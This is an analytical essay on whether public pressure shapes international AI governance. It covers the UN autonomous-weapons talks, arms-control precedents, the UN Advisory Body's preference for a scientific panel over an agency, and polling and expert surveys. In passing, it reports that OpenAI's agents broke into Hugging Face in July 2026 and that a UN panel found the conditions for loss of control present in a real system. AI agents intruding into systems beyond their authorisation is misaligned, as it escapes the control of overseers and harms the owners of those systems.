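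*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way during the last night. Its negotiators first dropped the promise of a binding protocol. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November they offered to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By 3:30 the text said only that states would "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but Stanciuc also reports that supporters of binding rules softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

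JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that, under the final decision, government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. The decision is a small advance, because the experts' previous task was only to formulate elements of a possible instrument. But the United States and Russia can still block a binding text in 2028.

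There is no sign in the ten countries compared here that stronger public opposition to autonomous weapons made a government more willing to accept a treaty. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had also resisted binding rules, Stanciuc reports. In the 2018 Ipsos survey, opposition to the weapons averaged 58% across those five countries, Russia and the United States. It also averaged 58% across Belgium, Brazil and Mexico, the only three of the seven countries behind the treaty proposal that Ipsos surveyed. Opposition was highest in Türkiye, at 78%, although its government resisted binding rules. Only 46% of Brazilians opposed the weapons, but their government led the push for such rules. Opinion may have changed since 2018, and ten countries are a small sample.

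Military interests explain the governments' positions better. Russia and the United States are developing these weapons and want to stay free to do so, as KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes. Fear of Russia seems to matter too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland abstained in the UN vote of December 2024, about a year before they began to leave the landmine treaty.

The conference also took place two months after the alarm of September 2026, when AI had been in the news for weeks. Neither the United States nor Russia gave way, although most people already opposed autonomous weapons and diplomats had been preparing for years. If general fear of AI could quickly produce binding international rules, autonomous weapons should have been a promising subject for them.

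### Conditions that recur

Four conditions seem to have helped earlier campaigns: a simple demand, a substitute for the technology, cheap ways to check compliance, and a great power that wanted an agreement. The table shows how far each was present.

| Case | Simple demand | Substitute | Cheap checking | Willing great power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | No, a complex plan | No | No | Only the United States, on its own terms | No agreement |
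| Nuclear freeze | Yes | No | Partly, by satellite | Neither at first, both by 1987 | No freeze; a narrower treaty after seven years |
| Ozone layer | Yes | Yes, in development | Yes | United States | Binding cuts 13 years after the first warning |
| Landmines | Yes | Yes, for most armies | Partly | No | A ban after five years, without three great powers |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Partly, weapons with human operators | No | No | Drafting after 13 years, legal force undecided |
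| Advanced AI | Partly | Partly | Not yet | No | Mostly voluntary commitments by December 2026 |

A ban on superintelligence is a simple slogan, but its supporters disagree about what a ban would require. The campaign against landmines did not have this difficulty, because everyone knew what a landmine was. The nuclear freeze campaign suggests that a simple demand is still useful for attracting supporters, even if governments end up agreeing to something else.

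If companies stopped building more powerful AI, a hospital or a bank could for some purposes keep using today's models or specialised ones. But leading companies and armed forces want AI that is better than their rivals', so weaker models are no substitute for them. DuPont could expect to make money from selling replacements for CFCs, but an AI company that gave up its most advanced models would have nothing comparable to sell.

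Checking compliance with an AI agreement would be harder than it was for CFCs, though perhaps easier than for autonomous weapons. A drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one with a human operator, because the difference may be only in the software. The chips for training advanced AI come from a few manufacturers, as CFCs did, but counting chips does not show what they are computing. The American planners of 1946 avoided a similar problem by proposing international ownership of all dangerous nuclear plants, which is one reason some people propose a nuclear-style agency or a joint laboratory for AI.

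The absence of a great power is probably the most serious obstacle. The middle powers that banned landmines could protect their own citizens without the United States, Russia or China, but they could not do so by banning superintelligence only among themselves.

The ozone case is more encouraging for campaigners who have mainly won national rules. American consumers helped bring about a domestic law that gave American companies a reason to want a treaty, so consumers never had to demand one. AI companies could react to strict domestic laws in the same way, or they could spend money on getting those laws repealed. Seeking repeal would have been harder for DuPont to justify once scientists had found the ozone hole.

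Five chosen cases cannot prove a rule, because four conditions can combine in 16 ways and most of those combinations remain untested. Conditions that explain a result are also easier to find when the result is already known, and some entries in the table are matters of judgement. The cases do not fit neatly either, since landmine campaigners succeeded without a willing great power, and CFC substitutes were partly a product of regulation. A fair test would also include campaigns that failed early and were forgotten, and agreements that states reached with little public pressure. In 1972, for example, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, although no mass movement comparable to the freeze campaign had demanded it.

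## Does public pressure decide which designs are taken seriously?

In 2023, company heads and the UN secretary-general spoke in favour of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By December 2026, governments had created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue instead. Public pressure could still have influenced that choice, because frightened voters, campaigners and journalists make some designs easier to propose than others.

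### How pressure could favour one design

People who know little about AI can judge a proposal by comparing AI with something familiar. Inspectors seem the natural remedy if AI resembles the atomic bomb, and a panel of scientists seems natural if it resembles climate change. Campaigners have mostly used the nuclear comparison, yet governments copied the climate model. Familiar comparisons seem to help a proposal get considered, but they haven't determined which proposal governments adopt.

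Campaigners also need a demand that fits in one sentence. More than 130,000 people have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but it would be hard to organize a street protest for a common definition of AI incidents. Simple demands can reach a legislature, as the British and American bills to ban superintelligence show, though there is little sign so far that they get further than complicated ones.

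When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident drew attention to a remedy that specialists had already proposed, much as the theory of policy windows predicts. In 2024, a UN advisory group had recommended that states voluntarily tell one another about AI incidents that overwhelmed their own agencies. After the break-in, all four guests at the Security Council wanted better sharing of information about incidents, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting them.

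Leaders might also choose the kind of body that people trust. When the Chicago Council asked Americans who should regulate advanced technology, more chose researchers and academics than the federal government or international organisations, so a scientific panel should suit them. But people in six countries preferred international agreements with some enforcement, which a panel can't provide. A leader who wanted to follow public opinion could have used these results to justify either a panel or an agency.

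Finally, a leader under pressure may want to be seen acting while committing to as little as possible. The White House accord of September 2026 fits this well. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes it as mainly about self-regulation. But leaders also prefer measures that demand little of them when nobody is pressing them. The Council of Europe began work on its AI convention in 2019, long before the public alarm about AI, and still left large gaps for private companies and national security.

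### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Guterres convened on 26 October 2023, made the best-documented choice between designs. According to the UN, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. Guterres had first proposed such a group in 2020, so the idea predates the alarm of 2023, though that alarm may have helped turn it into a working body.

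The group could have recommended an agency, since its terms of reference invited detailed proposals on the "functions, form, and timelines for a new international agency". Its members included senior people from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also people who shared the campaigners' fears. Jaan Tallinn has funded campaigns about extinction, and Yi Zeng had signed the letter calling for a pause.

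The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), put off choosing an institution because the members wanted to decide what it should do before deciding what it should look like. They listed seven functions and ranked them by "hardness", roughly the amount of authority each would need. Watching for new developments and building scientific agreement were at the soft end, and making states and companies comply with norms was at the hard end.

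They also estimated how long each task would take to set up:

| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | 6–12 months |
| Common standards | 12–24 months |
| Negotiating norms or treaties | 24–36 months |
| Enforcement, emergency response and verification | More than 36 months |

These estimates gave any government that wanted quick results a reason to prefer a panel. They proved optimistic, as the scientific panel did not publish its preliminary report until July 2026, 22 months after the Advisory Body finished its work.

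In September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and five other measures, including a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an agency. The members wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one with the power to verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted to focus on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

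Their technical objections concerned the nuclear comparison. Nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and states control much of what a country needs to produce it, whereas AI has a huge range of uses and companies hold many of its strongest capabilities. The IAEA offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees that they would not build nuclear weapons. The Advisory Body noted that these weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and expected AI weapons to be neither. This objection, like the one Vadim Kozyulin later made in Lenta.ru, applies better to using AI than to training the largest models.

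The members found fault with other comparisons too. International aviation rules work partly because civilian aircraft are easy to tell from military ones, whereas civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are hard to tell apart. CERN was a better model for sharing benefits, but they thought AI needed a more distributed approach than experimental physics. They had looked at 11 existing institutions for the interim report and concluded that none was suitable to copy exactly. Specialists reason by analogy as much as campaigners do, but the members had more analogies to choose from and examined where each one failed.

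### Whom the Advisory Body consulted

None of the consultations the Advisory Body lists was a poll of the general public. After its interim report, it held 18 detailed discussions with more than 500 experts and more than 40 meetings with governments, UN agencies and others. It also received over 250 written submissions from more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals. UN staff surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries about the risks of AI, and drew the first invitees from their own contacts and those of the Advisory Body's members.

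Public concern could still reach the members indirectly, through the news or submissions from campaign groups. Hickok and colleagues say that their organisation's proposal for an international panel, which was a five-point plan rather than a petition, informed the recommendation to create one. Campaign groups have good reason to emphasise their own influence, and the UN's climate panel was an obvious precedent, but this is at least a plausible case of organised pressure affecting a design.

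The members wrote in 2023 that the opportunities and risks of AI had "seized public interest", and that any global institution must try to gain citizens' trust. In 2024 they described meeting people who feared extinction, and a footnote cited the statement that company heads and scientists had signed. But they did not give public opinion as a reason for or against an agency.

The conditions they suggested for reconsidering were the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. They did not include public demand either. The UN's scientific panel arguably reported the first of these conditions in September 2026, when it concluded that the conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system. Stanciuc reported that by the next day, leaders and ministers from 21 countries,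 together with the European Commission, had asked UN members to consider a new institution that could verify compliance.

The Advisory Body had set aside the idea of an agency, but its members had said what kind of incident should revive it. Alarm over an incident of that kind later revived the idea, which then gained its most official supporters. The United States and China did not sign, however, and the framework that Guterres requested in November left open whether there would be an agency.

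### Popular designs and adopted designs

The table compares nine designs. "Great power" here means the United States or China, since they have the most advanced AI. The poll results come from surveys discussed earlier. They are only a rough guide because the surveys covered different countries and years and often asked about something slightly different. A design counts as adopted if governments have set it up or signed it, even if it binds nobody.

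| Design | Polled support | Campaign backing | Great-power backing | Adopted by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | No direct figure; Americans prefer researchers as regulators | Specialist groups | China, which wants the UN to lead | Yes |
| Inspection agency | 78% of British voters for a global watchdog | Company heads in 2023; some campaigners | Neither for inspections | No |
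| Joint laboratory | 38% of Americans confident in a body like CERN (2018) | A few researchers and campaigners | Neither | No |
| Red lines treaty | 74% of Americans for a treaty on autonomous weapons | Strong; over 300 prominent signatories | Neither for a binding treaty | No; experts will draft rules on weapons |
| Superintelligence ban | 60% of Britons | Strongest; over 130,000 signatures | Neither | No |
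| Guterres's framework | 55% of American voters for shared standards | Moderate | Neither has committed to it | No |
| Paris Call | The same 55% | Moderate; some campaigners find it too weak | Neither among the first signatories | Yes, as a voluntary promise |
| US-China incident channel | No direct figure | Scientists and company heads, for incident reporting in general | Both | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | No direct figure | Little from the main campaigns on advanced AI | United States, which signed | Yes |

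Great-power backing predicts adoption better than polled support or campaigning does. Governments adopted all three designs with such backing and one of the six without it. They adopted only one of the five designs for which a poll found majority support, and that one was a voluntary promise. They adopted neither of the two designs with the largest campaigns.

This doesn't mean that popularity harms a design. Campaigners concentrate on strict measures because governments won't adopt them without pressure, and pollsters ask about measures that people are arguing over. A reporting channel that two governments are willing to set up doesn't need a petition. Polls on the panel, the channel and the convention might also have found majority support.

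Nine cases are very weak evidence. If great-power backing had nothing to do with adoption, the three backed designs would all be among the four adopted ones about one time in 21. That figure depends on whether China's 2023 statement of support for UN talks on an international AI institution counts as backing for an agency. If it does, four designs had great-power backing and three of them were adopted, and chance alone would produce a match at least that good one time in six. The designs also overlap, and choosing the best of several measures after seeing the results makes any pattern look stronger than it is.

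The measure is also partly circular. The two powers were the incident channel's only members, so their support for it and its adoption were the same event.

The burden a design imposes would predict its adoption at least as well. The four adopted designs require little of the companies building advanced AI, while an agency, a joint laboratory, a treaty of red lines or a ban would require much more of somebody. Great powers may simply back designs that place little burden on them. Separating the two explanations would require a demanding design that a great power supported or an undemanding one that both great powers opposed, and the table has no clear example of either.

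### Do specialists and powerful states decide instead?

A rival explanation is that specialists supply the designs, powerful states reject the ones they dislike, and public pressure mainly affects when governments act. Much of the record fits this explanation. Specialists had proposed a panel, incident reporting and common tests before the alarm of 2026, and US opposition made a new global authority unlikely however many people wanted one. The Advisory Body's remark about member states' appetite shows that the possibility of states refusing a design can influence it before anyone votes.

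But powerful states can't block every proposal. Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly and none has a veto, so a majority can create a panel or a dialogue that a great power dislikes. Poorer countries have used the UN to get attention for their own priorities. Hickok and colleagues report that at the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries build AI skills, both close to what the Advisory Body had recommended. American or European fears of losing control over AI would not have led to either one. A great power's refusal matters far more when a design needs access to its data centres.

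Voters have also decided the content of policy directly, through ballot measures. When Americans rejected data centres this way in November 2026, no specialist or foreign government could overrule them. Voters have no such direct say over a treaty. Their own government, other governments and usually a group of advisers shape it, and any of these can replace what the public asked for with something milder.

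There would be better evidence that public pressure affects the content of international measures if a government accepted one it had firmly rejected, soon after public opinion hardened and without a new incident or foreign offer to explain the change. The closest example is the joint "guardrails" that Trump discussed with Xi in November 2026. But Trump was also responding to China, and he gave no details that would show what he had accepted.

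### What experts expect and what the public wants

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts about AI between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. More than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, according to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. CFR then asked the experts what could change their estimates.

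Over 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% expected it to have minimal effect. Only 44% thought protests against AI would make governance more coherent, and 35% expected them to have little effect. The remaining fifth or so must have expected protests to fragment governance further. Over 70% also expected a binding treaty to make governance more coherent, but that is close to true by definition.

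Brandt and Segal's shorter account, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describes an accident as the most likely trigger for change according to the experts. But the survey itself, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked what effect each event would have, not how likely it was, so an accident could have a large effect and still be less likely than a protest.

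The survey ended only weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, which began to test the experts' forecast. The questionnaire described a serious accident or security incident "with international repercussions", which the break-in arguably was. Governments cooperated more afterwards, but through separate arrangements: the Paris Call, Britain's plan for the G20 and the channel between Washington and Beijing. The coherent end of CFR's scale describes all major countries following common rules with enforcement. Nothing close to that happened in the autumn, though the experts were forecasting for 2035 and may have had a more harmful accident in mind.

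Experts and the public agree that governments are falling behind. Only 5% of CFR's respondents thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI, and Brandt and Segal cite a March 2026 poll in which 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. Both groups worry about jobs. The experts' other leading concerns were democratic backsliding and the capture of regulators by AI companies, while people in Public First's 15-country poll often mentioned loss of control and misuse.

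Experts and the public also seem to look to different institutions. The largest group of experts thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely starting point for binding global rules. In the experiment by Gallego and colleagues, the public cared most about many countries taking part and preferred the UN as leader. These views may be compatible, because the experts were predicting what would happen, while the public was choosing what it wanted. Someone could want a UN treaty and still expect the United States and China to decide whether it happens.

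CFR recruited mainly among its own members and those of partner institutes. Of those who gave their details, 41% were 65 or older and 84% were based in North America, so the results are weak evidence of what Chinese or African experts think.

Lundgren and Tallberg offer a fairer comparison because they asked everyone the same questions. They defined elites as highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. Elites were less inclined than other people to put safety ahead of innovation, and more inclined to have governments rather than companies make the rules. The two groups did not differ significantly on whether rules should be national or international. If people like these choose the designs, the rules may be less strict than the public would like, but there is no reason to expect them to be less international.

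### Can pressure favour a poor design?

Public pressure can favour responding to the last accident over preventing the next one. Incident reporting helps when somebody notices a failure and survives to report it, but it would do much less against a first accident too severe to recover from, which many campaigners fear. People's preference for international rules on user data over rules on autonomous weapons suggests that a popular agreement could also miss the main danger.

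A strict treaty could have side effects that some of its supporters dislike. In the CFR survey, 43% of experts thought a binding treaty would concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these experts were thinking of nuclear arms control, which limited how many states had the weapons. People who mainly fear losing control of AI might accept that concentration, but it is the outcome that people who mainly fear the power of a few companies want to prevent.

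Specialists can also misjudge. In 2024, the Advisory Body decided that the case for an agency was not yet strong enough, but warned that once a threat emerged, it might be too late to respond. It estimated that verification would take more than three years to set up. If states had started in September 2024, they still would not have had a working system when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they would have been nearly two years closer to one. An agency built that early might also have been a poor fit for the AI of 2024. Still, acting on public alarm could have been reasonable insurance, even though the technical objections were sound.

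Public support can also matter after an institution is set up. Sargent and colleagues argue that people may resist even technically sound oversight if they distrust the institution in charge. Lundgren and Tallberg expect rules that match citizens' preferences to win more compliance and trust. On this view, a design that experts rate slightly lower could work better in the long run than the one they prefer if it has firm public support.

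Some international institutions last without wide public awareness. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has lasted for decades although few voters have heard of it. It isn't based on a treaty. Instead, countries review one another, and the main penalty is damage to a country's reputation. An AI body that only set technical standards might survive in the same way.

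A body that could close a data centre or delay a popular product would be much more visible, and would need supporters when a government wanted to leave it. In the United States, those supporters may come disproportionately from richer households. In Sargent and colleagues' survey, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership to run advanced AI over "none of the above" were more than twice as high for people with household incomes of at least $50,000 as for those with incomes under $25,000, after adjusting for age, sex and views on AI. A president already opposed to global control of AI could easily campaign against an agency supported mainly by better-off voters.
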